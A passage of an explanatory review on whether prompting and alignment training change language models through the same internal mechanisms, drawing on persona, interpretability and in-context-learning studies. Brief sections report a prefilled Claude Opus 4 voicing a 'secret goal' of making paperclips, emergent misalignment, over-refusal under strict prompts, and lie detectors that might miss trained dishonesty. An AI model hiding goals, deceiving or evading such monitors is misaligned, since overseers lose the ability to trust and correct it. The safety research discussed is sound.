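# Do prompting and alignment training change a language model through the same mechanisms?

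## How prompts and training each change what a model does

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People can change how it behaves by adding instructions, examples or a character description to the text it receives, which is called in-context conditioning. They can also train the model further, which changes the numbers inside it. Training meant to make a model behave as its developers intend is called alignment training. Both prompting and further training can produce a helpful assistant, an overcautious one or a villainous one. Researchers disagree about whether the two methods work through the same internal causes, and about whether each still adds anything once the other is in place.

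Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used both prompting and training to make Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, speak as Charles Darwin. For the prompted version, they wrote a system prompt, which is text placed before the conversation. It began "You are Charles Darwin", set the scene in Victorian England around 1882, described a modest and evidence-driven prose style, and ruled out any knowledge of DNA or mention of being an AI. For the trained version, they gave a similar prompt to a different model, Claude Sonnet 4, and collected its replies in character to 300 questions. For example, when asked about a smell that brings back a place, Claude described the damp vegetation of the Brazilian forests. They then trained Llama on these replies.

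The experiment was repeated for fifteen historical characters. When asked for facts such as a name, birthplace or era, the prompted models always gave answers that fitted the character, and the trained models did so 98.4 per cent of the time. The difference was larger on open-ended questions, such as what the character would do as ruler of the world. On a scale from 0 to 100 for how deeply in character the answers were, the prompted models scored 59 and the trained models 87. But the trained models kept the persona's system prompt during the test, so their score reflects the prompt and training together.

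### Weights, activations and attention

Developers build a model in stages. In the first, pretraining, they adjust it to predict how fragments of books, news articles, code and web discussions continue. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) calls the result a base model and describes what good prediction requires. Continuing a worked multiplication requires a method of multiplying, and continuing a story in which Linda asks David for a reference, unaware that he wants the same job, requires some representation of what each of them knows and wants. *LoRA Without Regret*, a study from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that leading models have more than a trillion adjustable numbers and learn from tens of trillions of tokens, which are short pieces of text. Alignment training comes afterwards and uses far less data.

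The adjustable numbers, called weights, stay the same while a model answers, but its activations vary with the input. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, a vector, and passes it through a stack of layers that revise it. The activations are the vectors along the way. Each layer contains a component called attention, which lets the computation at one token draw on the vectors at other tokens. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) explain in *PatchLens* that a token can draw on earlier tokens but never on later ones. A Darwin prompt at the start of a conversation therefore feeds into the activations at every later token, in both the user's question and the answer so far, but nothing the user types afterwards can alter the prompt's own activations. At the last layer, the model converts its final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends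 it to the text and runs again.

A model's output on each run depends only on its weights and the input text. Much of the computation inside a layer is multiplying an incoming vector *x* by a matrix of weights *W*, which gives an output *h* = *Wx*. A prompt changes *x*, because attention mixes the prompt's content into it, but doesn't change *W*. Training replaces *W* with *W* + Δ*W*, so the same text produces a different *h*. A prompt's effect ends when its text is no longer in the input, while a change in the weights is present in every conversation, including kinds that nobody anticipated during training.

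Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the usual goal of training on examples as making this sum as large as possible:

Σ log P(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₍₁…ₜ₋₁₎)

Here *x* stands for the whole prompt, *y*ₜ for the token at position *t* in the desired answer, and the remaining term for the part of the answer before it. The sum runs over all tokens in all examples. In the Darwin case, *x* includes "Who are you?" and *y* is a reply about a naturalist from Down House in Kent. The training program calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would make the desired tokens more probable, adjusts all the weights slightly in those directions, and moves on to the next batch. Because the sum depends only on the model's output, many different changes inside the model could raise it equally well, so researchers need experiments to find out which one took place.

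### The varieties of each

The simplest form of in-context conditioning is an instruction, such as a request for short answers. A persona prompt like Darwin's is a longer instruction that describes a character's traits, values and claimed knowledge. A user can also show the behaviour through examples instead of describing it, and the model picks up the task or the style. This is in-context learning, which *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) contrasts with the in-weights learning that happens during training. In-context learning is enough to make a base model act as a rudimentary assistant. Marks and colleagues describe an early method that placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request, so that the most likely continuation was another helpful answer.

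The number of examples matters a great deal. Sturgeon and colleagues also tried to evoke their historical characters with first-person biographical questions and answers that did not give a name. With two such pairs, the model never took on the intended identity. It did so in 25 per cent of its answers with ten pairs and, on average, in 50 per cent with 32, though some famous figures reached 80 to 100 per cent while obscure ones stayed at zero.

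A user with access to the raw input can also write the beginning of the model's answer. Marks and colleagues describe a case in which a user asked Claude Opus 4 only what made it different from other assistants, but someone had begun the reply with a private thought about not revealing "my secret goal of". The model continued with "making paperclips", a common goal of rogue AIs in fiction.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes a model more likely to produce a set of example answers. Preference training uses pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse; a common version is direct preference optimisation (DPO). In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring system grades them, and training makes highly graded answers more likely. A grade carries little information, roughly one bit for a whole attempt by Thinking Machines' estimate, whereas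 the information in SFT grows with the number of tokens. Reinforcement learning can therefore specify very little of the wording and has to build on answers the model already produces at least occasionally.

Character training combines several of these methods to give a model a lasting personality. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published the first open recipe for it and used it to train eleven personas, ranging from poetic to malevolent. For each persona, they wrote a constitution of about ten first-person statements. A teacher model answered a set of prompts with the constitution in its system prompt, and a smaller student model answered the same prompts without it. The researchers then used DPO to train the student, making answers like the teacher's more probable than the student's own. Next, the student generated 10,000 reflections on its own character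 and 2,000 conversations with itself, and the researchers trained it on those texts with SFT.

The teacher is sarcastic or loving because of its prompt, and training gives the same manner to a student that receives no such prompt. When the teacher and student are the same model, researchers call this context distillation. Claude also wrote the Darwin data under a persona prompt. But the student learns only from the teacher's text, and could produce similar text through quite different internal mechanisms.

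### Tools for looking inside

In the 2026 lecture *An Introduction to Character Training*, Lambert places a third kind of control between prompting and training, which is to change the model's activations directly while it runs. This is usually done with a steering vector. Bigelow and colleagues built theirs by running a model on two contrasting sets of inputs, recording the activations at the final token in one layer, averaging each set and subtracting one average from the other. The result is a direction *d* in activation space. Adding it during a later run changes an activation *v* to *v* + *m·d*, where *m* sets the strength. A persona vector is built the same way for a character trait, for instance by subtracting the average activation for frank answers from the average for flattering ones. Since researchers usually obtain these vectors by prompting, they can check whether training moves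 activations in the same direction.

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations without changing them. Probes can work because models represent many features as linear directions, for which *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) cites a large body of evidence. Sturgeon and colleagues trained a truth probe on the activations for 800 true and 800 false statements. They applied it to claims such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", which is false but which Darwin would have accepted. If playing Darwin changed what the model represents as true, the probe's score for that claim should rise. They concede that the probe may respond to how coherent or likely a statement is rather than to whether it is true.

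A probe can detect information that the model never uses, so researchers test what causes a behaviour with activation patching. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter saves one activation from the Eiffel Tower run and inserts it at the matching place in the Colosseum run. If the answer changes to "Paris", that activation was sufficient to produce the difference between the two answers. The experimenter can also patch activations between a model and its fine-tuned copy.

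*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that a component can be sufficient for a behaviour without being necessary for it. To test necessity, the experimenter starts from a run that shows the behaviour and overwrites parts of it until the behaviour breaks. This test can give a different result from the test for sufficiency. If either of two components can produce the behaviour alone, restoring one brings the behaviour back, but removing one changes nothing because the other can still produce it. Patching also detects only what differs between the two runs, so patching between a Darwin run and an ordinary run will miss any machinery that both use, such as whatever produces grammatical English.

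Many of the training experiments use a low-rank adapter, or LoRA, a method introduced by Hu and colleagues. LoRA freezes the original weight matrix *W*₀ and trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product is added to it, so that *h* = *W*₀*x* + *BAx*. A weight matrix with 12,288 rows and columns, the size in GPT-3, holds about 151 million numbers. At rank 64, the setting in both the Darwin study and *Open Character Training*, *B* and *A* for such a matrix would together hold about 1.6 million. Thinking Machines found that LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning on the small and medium datasets typical of alignment training, but falls behind once the data exceed the adapter's capacity. This gives some support for applying LoRA results to the full training that companies carry out. However, Thinking Machines compared prediction error and reward, and two models can match on both while differing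 internally.

### Why the answer matters

Testing a prompt takes minutes, while training a large model takes data, hardware and days of work. If prompting and training change a model through the same mechanisms, a developer could put a sample of planned training data in a prompt and see in advance how training on it would change the model. This could show, for example, whether a narrow set of bad examples would cause the broad misbehaviour known as emergent misalignment. If the mechanisms differ, the prompt test could show no problem even though training would cause one.

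Training a model under one prompt can change its answers without that prompt. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a case in ChatGPT, which offered a "Nerdy" personality with its own system prompt. During reinforcement learning, the reward for this personality turned out to favour answers that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Trainers applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without it. Testing the Nerdy prompt before training could have revealed a playful style, but not that the mentions would spread to answers without the prompt.

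In the same case, a prompt evidently suppressed a trained habit without removing it from the weights. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause of the habit, so the company added an instruction against mentioning goblins to Codex, its coding tool. It also published a command that removes the instruction, for users who wanted the goblins back.

Safety faults may be hard to fix with a prompt. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models the same requests under different system prompts. They measured separately how well each model tells unsafe requests from safe ones and how readily it refuses. The prompts mostly changed how readily the models refused. If training has left a model poor at recognising unsafe requests, a stricter prompt will therefore tend to make it refuse more harmless requests as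 well as more harmful ones.

How much a prompt can change behaviour also depends on the model. *Mind the GAP* (2026) compared how safely six models used software tools under system prompts that were neutral, stressed safety or encouraged tool use. GPT-5.2's rate of safe behaviour ranged from 16 to 73 per cent across the prompts, while Claude's ranged from 74 to 95 per cent. The paper attributes Claude's safety largely to training and much of GPT-5.2's to the prompt. That is plausible, but GPT-5.2's responsiveness to prompts also comes partly from training, and Claude had little room to improve beyond 95 per cent.

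The question also matters to safety researchers, who need models that lie or scheme to test lie detectors and monitoring systems. The easiest way to get such a model is to prompt for it. Whether a prompted model is a fair stand-in for one with the same fault in its weights depends on what the test measures. Sturgeon and colleagues found that role-play prompts barely changed their model's representation of truth, while the training that produces emergent misalignment changed it considerably more. A detector that looks for a gap between a model's statements and what it represents as true might therefore work on a model prompted to lie but fail on one whose dishonesty comes from training.

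## What it would mean for the two to share a mechanism

Suppose a persona prompt and a round of training each make a model answer as Charles Darwin. The claim that both work through the same mechanism has four possible meanings, each stronger than the one before.

The weakest claim is that the prompted model and the trained model behave the same way, giving similar answers to the same questions. A stronger claim is that they share an internal variable. On this view, the prompt and the training both produce Darwin's answers by changing the same quantity in the activations, such as a direction that tracks which character is speaking. A still stronger claim is that they share a computation, in which the same steps set that variable and the same later steps turn it into words. The strongest claim is that they also share an origin, because pretraining had already built the variable and the steps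 around it, and the prompt and the training only put them to use.

Identical behaviour is weak evidence for the other three. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six methods for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four methods sort the list, and two look for duplicates by counting. Sun and Toneva built 100 networks for each method. All 600 were at least 96 per cent accurate, so accuracy did not show which method a network used. Examining a network's internals may not identify a single mechanism either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to report whether exactly one of two inputs was true, then searched it exhaustively. Several different parts of the network could reproduce its behaviour perfectly, and two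 different algorithms both matched its internal states.

Prompting and training could set the same variable through different computations. A prompted model has to infer the speaker's identity from the text, using attention to carry information from "You are Charles Darwin" to later tokens. A trained model with no prompt has no such text, but its altered weights might set the variable to the same value regardless of the input. The later layers would then process the two cases in the same way, even though the earlier layers had set the variable by different means.

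A shared computation could also have no shared origin, if alignment training built a new step that prompts then relied on. To establish a shared origin, researchers would have to find the particular variable and steps in the base model. General traces of pretraining are not enough, because they appear in many kinds of behaviour. For example, *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 counted the letters in a list. It was right 97 per cent of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17 per cent when it was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in written text.

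### What counts as the same variable

Ku and colleagues use the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels for describing information-processing systems. The computational level is the problem the system solves, the algorithmic level is the representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level is the physical parts that carry them out. For example, all flying birds face the same aerodynamic problem, but species solve it with different patterns of flapping and soaring.

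Prompting and training can't be the same at the implementation level, since only training changes the weights. Similar behaviour shows at most that the prompted model and the trained model solve the same problem. The disagreement is therefore mainly about the algorithmic level, that is, whether the two models use the same representations and steps.

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple algorithm truly describes what a network does. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, illustrate it with a task about two pairs of shapes. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or if neither does. A simple algorithm records whether the first pair matches, records whether the second pair matches, and compares the two records. To test whether a network works this way, an experimenter picks a group of neurons as the counterpart of the first record and proceeds as follows:

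1. Run the network on triangle–triangle and triangle–square. One pair matches and the other doesn't, so the answer is "false".
2. Run it on square–triangle and triangle–triangle, and save the activations of the chosen neurons. They should now record that the first pair does not match.
3. Repeat the first run with the saved activations in place. According to the algorithm, neither pair now matches, so the network should answer "true".

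This is activation patching with a specific prediction for the result of each swap. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps in which the network and the algorithm give the same output. It lets researchers say that an algorithm fits a network approximately.

Two algorithms could explain the Darwin case. In one, the prompt and the training both set the same variable for the character, and that variable determines the answer. In the other, each sets its own variable, and either variable can produce Darwin's answers. Both algorithms would produce the same conversations, but an experimenter could distinguish them by holding the variable that the prompt sets at its value for the default assistant. The training would then lose its effect along with the prompt under the first algorithm, but keep it under the second.

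A variable need not correspond to particular neurons. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a network trained on the shapes task. No separate groups of neurons matched the algorithm's records, but researchers found a match after rotating the space of activations, which means the records were stored along directions spread across many neurons.

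Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated, rather than just a rotation, any network that solves a task can be matched to any algorithm for that task, under fairly mild assumptions. In their experiments, flexible mappings reached 100 per cent interchange accuracy even on language models with random weights, which could not do the task. A claim that prompting and training share a variable therefore means little unless the researcher limits the mapping in advance, for example to linear directions.

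Geiger and colleagues respond in the 2025 paper that a good explanation should also predict new cases. If a child who succeeds with shapes and faces is really comparing pairs by whether they match, the child should succeed with arrows too. Likewise, a direction found with questions about Darwin's birthplace should also control what the model says Darwin would do as ruler of the world.

In *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) come close to showing such a variable, but only for prompts. They gave Llama 3 8B examples of a relation between words, along with corrupted prompts whose examples no longer fitted a single relation. The model's activations at each token have 4,096 dimensions. Copying 68 to 73 of these from a run on an uncorrupted prompt into a run on a corrupted one restored 78.8 per cent of the lost accuracy, while copying all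 the others restored none. When they copied in the values for a different relation, the model's answers shifted towards that relation. This is good evidence that a small set of dimensions carries the task from the examples to the answer. The experiment doesn't show how the earlier layers compute those values, or whether fine-tuning on the same relation would change them.

### Sharing a mechanism and adding an effect

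Whether prompting and training share a mechanism is a different question from whether one adds anything to the other. The two could work differently even if training adds nothing to a prompt, and they could work the same way even if it does add something.

Two mechanisms can be separate and still fill in for each other. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one attention layer of a language model during factual recall, another layer compensated, so disabling the first had less effect than its normal contribution would suggest. A prompt and a trained change could likewise work through separate mechanisms even if each can make the other unnecessary.

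However, *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) attributes some apparent backup behaviour to counterweights, which are components that already oppose the main effect in the intact model. When an experimenter removes the source of the main effect, the counterweight's opposition also weakens, so the output changes less than expected even though no other component has taken over. If a behaviour survives the removal of a trained change, it therefore doesn't follow that the prompt provided an equivalent backup mechanism.

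The opposite case is a single shared variable on which two influences add up. Bigelow and colleagues found this pattern for in-context examples and steering vectors. They asked Llama 3.1 8B yes-or-no questions about statements that fitted personas such as a psychopath, with up to 128 examples in the prompt. They modelled its answers with a single belief about whether the persona applied:

log [P(*c*|*x*) / P(*c*′|*x*)] = log [P(*c*) / P(*c*′)] + log [P(*x*|*c*) / P(*x*|*c*′)]

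Here *c* is the persona, *c*′ is its absence and *x* is the set of examples. The left side is the log-odds of the persona, which is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the probability of its absence. The first term on the right is the log-odds before any examples are given, which steering changes. The second is how much better the examples fit the persona than its absence. Predictions from this equation correlated at 0.98 with the language model's probabilities on held-out data.

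Equal changes in log-odds can produce very different changes in probability. Suppose the log-odds start at −4, a probability of about 2 per cent, and each influence adds 4. The first raises the probability to 50 per cent and the second to 98 per cent. A third would add less than 2 percentage points, because the probability is already close to 100 per cent. So two influences on the same variable can both appear strong, or one can appear to have almost no effect, depending on the starting point. Bigelow and colleagues tested steering rather than training, so their results don't show whether the effects of training and prompts add up in this way.

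To see how a prompt and training combine, an experimenter compares the model with neither, with each alone and with both, preferably in log-odds so that a ceiling doesn't hide an effect. The three possible relations are:

| Relation | What the intervention would show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Adding one has the same effect whether or not the other is present. | Training gives a model Darwin's opinions. A request for brevity shortens its answers as much as it did before training. |
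| Complementary | Each adds or enables something that the other does not. | Training teaches a company's refund rules, and a prompt assigns the role of its support agent. Correct replies in that role require both. |
| Redundant | Once one is present, adding the other changes little. | A prompt asks for politeness from a model that training has already made polite. |

Prompting and training can be both independent and complementary, if each contributes a different part of the behaviour without altering the other's effect. The relation can also vary between behaviours. With the historical characters, for instance, training added nothing to the prompt on basic facts, but it did on open-ended questions.

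### Where the paths meet

Prompting and training can't be completely independent, because the trained weights process every prompt. If a prompt changes a layer's input from *x* to *x* + Δ*x*, and training changes its weights from *W* to *W* + Δ*W*, the output is:

(*W* + Δ*W*)(*x* + Δ*x*) = *Wx* + *W*Δ*x* + Δ*Wx* + Δ*W*Δ*x*

*W*Δ*x* is the effect of the prompt without the training, and Δ*Wx* is the effect of the training without the prompt. The last term, Δ*W*Δ*x*, requires both, and it is zero only if the weight change has no effect on what the prompt added to the input. Even then, the prompt and the training could interact in the nonlinear steps that follow or in later layers. In practice, calling them independent means that their interaction is too small to matter for the behaviour in question.

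Prompting and training must also both affect a model's output through the next-token probabilities its last layer produces. They share this variable only in a trivial sense, because any two ways of making a model produce the same word share it too, so this can't be what people disagree about.

How well agreement on tested questions predicts agreement on others depends on where the effects of prompting and training first converge inside the model. If they converge at a general representation of character, a prompt and a training set that produce the same answers to the tested questions should also do so for many untested ones, because that representation influences all of the answers. If they converge only near the output, agreement about Darwin's birthplace is weak evidence of how the prompted and trained models would each answer a question about politics.

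### Differences within each method

"Prompting" and "training" each cover several methods, which may not work the same way. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025), Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues compared two ways of prompting a model to do the same task. They either gave examples, such as Japan with Tokyo and Chile with Santiago, or instructed the model to name each country's capital.

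Each attention layer contains many heads, which draw information from earlier tokens in different ways. For about 50 simple tasks, the researchers recorded each head's average output on prompts that made the task clear. They then inserted that output into runs on uninformative prompts and measured how much it raised the probability of the right answer. Summing the average outputs of the 20 most effective heads gave a function vector, which is a steering vector for a task. In the best models, adding a function vector derived from instructions to a run with no instructions raised accuracy from below 20 per cent to above 50 per cent.

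Examples and instructions mostly relied on different heads. The top 20 heads for each shared seven in the 3-billion-parameter Llama models and only four in the 8-billion-parameter ones. Even four is well above chance, because the larger models have 1,024 heads and two random sets of 20 would usually share none. Davidson and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of prompt use different but partly overlapping mechanisms. They acknowledge that another method might find a common representation that theirs missed. Naming capitals is also a much simpler task than playing Darwin.

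Adding both vectors at once usually worked better than adding either alone, which may mean that each carries different information. But in some models, adding one of them twice worked about as well as adding both, so some of the gain may come from a stronger intervention rather than a second mechanism.

The study also shows how far prompting with instructions depends on training, using versions of the open model OLMo 2 from successive stages of its training. Vectors from examples worked at every stage, including in the base model. Vectors from instructions became more effective after SFT and again after DPO, while the final stage of reinforcement learning made little difference. However, instruction vectors taken from fully trained models worked nearly as well in three of the base models as in the trained versions, though they did little in the Llama 3.2 base models. This suggests that pretraining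 had already built the later steps that use such a vector, and that alignment training improved the earlier steps that produce it from an instruction. If so, pretraining and alignment training both contributed to the computation, and a simple yes or no to whether prompting and alignment training share a mechanism would leave that out.

These results also affect how to read any comparison between prompting and training. Suppose a Darwin prompt and Darwin training shared five of their top 20 heads. That would not prove that the mechanisms differ, because two kinds of prompt can overlap just as little. Davidson and colleagues compared prompts within their own study and found that, in the heads that examples and instructions shared, short and long instructions produced more similar activations than instructions and examples did.

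Sun and Toneva turn the same idea into a general test. They make variants of each model by altering parts that don't matter for the task, then check whether a model resembles its own variants more than it resembles the other model. A score near 1 means the test can't distinguish the two models, and a score near 0 means they are clearly different. Among their networks for checking lists, those using different sorting methods scored 0.43 against one another on average, but only 0.01 against those using counting methods. The test also worked on real language models completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two families.

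For Darwin, the comparison would need several prompts, some with descriptions and some with examples, and several trained models, some from SFT and some from DPO. If a prompted Darwin and a trained Darwin differ no more than two prompted Darwins do, their difference gives no reason to think that training works through a different mechanism from prompting.

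## The view that prompts and training both select a character the model already has

On one view, prompting and training change a model through the same mechanism, by selecting a character it learned in pretraining. A base model has learned to continue text by many kinds of writer, so it can already produce a helpful assistant, a Victorian naturalist or a con man. Prompting and training both change how probable each character is as the speaker of the next line. Prompting the model to speak as Darwin makes him more probable for one conversation, while training it to do so makes him more probable in every conversation.

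Marks and colleagues state this view most fully. They write that pretraining "teaches an LLM a distribution over personas" and that later training amounts to "updating this distribution using training episodes as evidence". The text of a conversation then updates the distribution further. They call this the persona selection model and do not claim that it is original. It combines two older ideas, a claim that alignment training teaches little and a theory of how models learn from examples in a prompt.

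### How little alignment training seems to teach

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the older claim, the superficial alignment hypothesis, in *LIMA*. It holds that a model gains almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment training adds little beyond a style and format for answering users. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to align a model. The team fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 questions and answers. Most came from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the team wrote most of the rest. All the answers were in the tone of a helpful assistant.

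Crowd workers then rated the model's answers to 300 new prompts as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43 per cent of cases, and equal to or better than those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65 per cent. The model could also hold a conversation, although none of its 1,000 training examples contained one. These results show that a small dataset can be enough to train a model to give good answers, but they are indirect evidence for the hypothesis, because a small dataset could still change a model's internal workings a good deal.

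Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, had the tuned chat version of Llama 2 7B answer 1,000 questions. At each position in an answer, they gave the base model the same question and the answer so far, and checked how it ranked the token the tuned model had chosen. The base model ranked that token first 77.7 per cent of the time and in its top three 92.2 per cent of the time. The tokens it ranked lower mostly concerned style or caution, such as "However", "cannot" and "Here", and the two models differed most at the start of an answer.

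We would expect this if a few opening words are enough to establish who is speaking. However, the base model was given the tuned model's preceding words at every step, so it never had to generate the opening itself. A percentage of tokens is also a poor measure of importance, since the single token "cannot" may determine whether a model refuses a request.

Lin and colleagues then replaced the training with a prompt, a method they named URIAL. The prompt contained general instructions and three fixed examples. Each example answer began by acknowledging the question, went through the points in order and closed with a summary. On the researchers' own set of 1,000 instructions, base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B with this prompt matched or beat the official tuned versions.

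The result did not carry over to most other models. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tried URIAL on nine base models using MT-Bench, an established test in which GPT-4 marks two-turn conversations out of 10. On the first turn, seven of the nine scored below their tuned counterparts. On the second turn all nine did, often by a wide margin:

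| Model | Base with URIAL, first turn | Tuned, first turn | Base with URIAL, second turn | Tuned, second turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

Some of URIAL's success also came from the settings used to generate text. Lin and colleagues always chose the most probable token and penalised repetition. With those settings and no examples, the base version of Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first turn, against 7.00 with URIAL. This gives the selection view some support, because it means that the model's most probable continuation was already close to what a passable assistant would write.

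Adding good examples to the prompt helped at first, but scores levelled off after 10 to 30 of them. The content of the examples mattered as well as their style. When Zhao and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B six examples with each answer paired with the wrong question, it scored 2.13, compared with 7.81 when the pairs were correct and 6.25 with no examples. The selection view can explain this too, because the mismatched answers are good evidence that the character giving them ignores questions.

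The view has more trouble explaining what happens when prompting and fine-tuning use the same examples. On the first turn, the two methods did equally well on Mistral with up to about 50 examples, and prompting did better on Llama 3.1 8B with between 3 and 30. None of the examples had a second turn, but fine-tuning on more of them improved second-turn answers. Putting more of them in the prompt made those answers worse than the base model's. If both methods only give the model the same evidence about who is speaking, they should change its answers in the same direction.

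One possible reply is that a prompt is also evidence about the document it belongs to. A page of single questions with single answers suggests that another question and answer will follow, rather than a conversation. In line with this, two-turn examples in the prompt raised Llama 3.1 8B's second-turn score from 5.31 to 6.44. This was still well below the tuned model's 7.73, although the tuned model had seen far more data.

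### How much information the training adds

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) fairly criticizes this line of work for showing that superficial methods can align a model to some degree without measuring how much of alignment is superficial. One difficulty is that "knowledge" and "format" have no agreed definitions. Critics of the hypothesis have pointed out that performance on many tasks keeps improving with a lot of further training, but whether that refutes the hypothesis depends on how one interprets it.

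Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace these words with a quantity. The complexity of a task T at performance δ is the length of the shortest program that reaches that performance. If the program may also use a model's weights θ, the shortest one will often be much shorter, and the saving measures how much the model contains about the task:

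I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ)

Under this definition, the hypothesis is that many tasks that are complex without a pretrained model become simple with one. A fine-tuning set, a small adapter and a prompt all count as parts of a program, so their lengths can be compared. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program exactly, but any working program gives an upper limit on it. The researchers tested mathematics, translation and instruction following on models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, and found programs as small as 151 kilobytes that performed strongly on some tasks.

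They also compared checkpoints from before and after alignment training. The pretrained models could perform strongly, but they typically needed programs of megabytes to gigabytes to reach their best performance. After alignment training, programs several orders of magnitude shorter worked as well. This is consistent with the hypothesis that the ability is largely present after pretraining, but a short prompt often could not elicit it. Alignment training added a good deal of information to the weights that someone would otherwise have had to supply.

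This is some evidence against the idea that training only picks a character, because picking one item from a list takes very little information. A character with a prior probability of one in a million takes about 20 bits to specify, while 151 kilobytes is 1.2 million bits. The comparison is loose, since the measured lengths are only upper limits and the tasks involved skills rather than personalities. But it suggests that selection, if it happens, is more likely to explain a model's manner and values than its mathematical ability.

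### Examples in a prompt as evidence

The other ancestor of the persona selection model is a theory of in-context learning. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from a prompt such as "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 continues with "Polish", although nobody trained it to learn from lists of examples. Their explanation is that each document in the pretraining data has a hidden concept that shapes all of it, such as "short biography". To predict the next word well, a model has to infer the concept from what came before, and it does the same with a prompt:

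p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) · p(concept | prompt)

The sum runs over all the concepts the model has learned. As examples accumulate, p(concept | prompt) concentrates on the concept that fits them best, so the prediction comes to depend mostly on that concept. Xie and colleagues describe this as "selecting" the concept. The examples make the biography concept more probable without changing what the model knows about biographies.

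Prompts do not look like pretraining documents. A prompt made of examples can jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", while a biography moves from name to nationality to occupation. Xie and colleagues proved that the model still selects the right concept if the evidence each example gives for it over the other concepts outweighs the error introduced by these unusual transitions. The weight on every other concept then shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. The proof assumes that the model has fitted its pretraining data perfectly, that the data come from a simple kind of random process (a mixture of hidden Markov models), and that the concept behind the prompt was among those in pretraining.

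They also trained small networks on synthetic data of this kind, called GINC. The networks learned from examples in their prompts, and the hidden concepts in the data were crucial for this. Larger networks learned better from prompts even when they predicted the pretraining data no better, which the theory does not explain.

It is doubtful that language models follow Bayes' rule. *AutoElicit* (2024) reports one objection, based on the martingale property. If the order of the data doesn't matter and a Bayesian reasoner extends a series with samples from its own predictions, its forecast should stay the same on average, because it has learned nothing new. A 2024 study found that language models' forecasts drift, and concluded that their in-context learning is not Bayesian. This counts against a literal reading of the theory, but a model could still shift between a limited set of learned concepts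 by a rule that only approximates Bayes'.

### An equation for the odds

Bigelow and colleagues give such a rule for personas, and its predictions are precise enough for an experiment to disprove. In their equation, the log-odds of a persona, log *o*, are its starting log-odds plus the evidence from the examples, and its probability is *o*/(1 + *o*). The remaining step is to work out how the starting log-odds and the evidence each depend on something an experimenter can set.

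Consider the examples first. The researchers assume that a hypothesis loses a fixed amount of log-likelihood for every answer that contradicts it. All the answers in their prompts fitted the persona, so the hypothesis that it applied lost nothing, and the hypothesis that it did not apply lost an amount proportional to *N*, the number of examples. The evidence should therefore grow in a straight line. Earlier experiments had shown that it grows more slowly, with the *n*th example adding roughly *A*/*n*^α. Adding up the contributions of all *N* examples gives approximately:

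*A* · *N*^(1−α) / (1−α) = γ*N*^(1−α)

Here γ equals *A*/(1−α). If α is 0, every example counts equally. If α is 0.5, doubling the evidence takes four times as many examples. A strict Bayesian reasoner who accepted the researchers' likelihood would have an α of 0, so the equation departs from Bayes' rule to fit the data.

Steering enters through the activations. Bigelow and colleagues assume that an activation is a weighted sum of directions, one for each concept, and that these directions are almost at right angles to one another. If β is the weight on the persona's direction, a simple linear classifier can read off the log-odds as *a*β + *b*, where *a* and *b* are constants. Adding the direction with strength *m* raises β to β + *m*. The log-odds therefore go up by *a* · *m*, whatever the prompt contains. This is why the researchers describe steering as a change to the starting odds, and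 it completes the equation:

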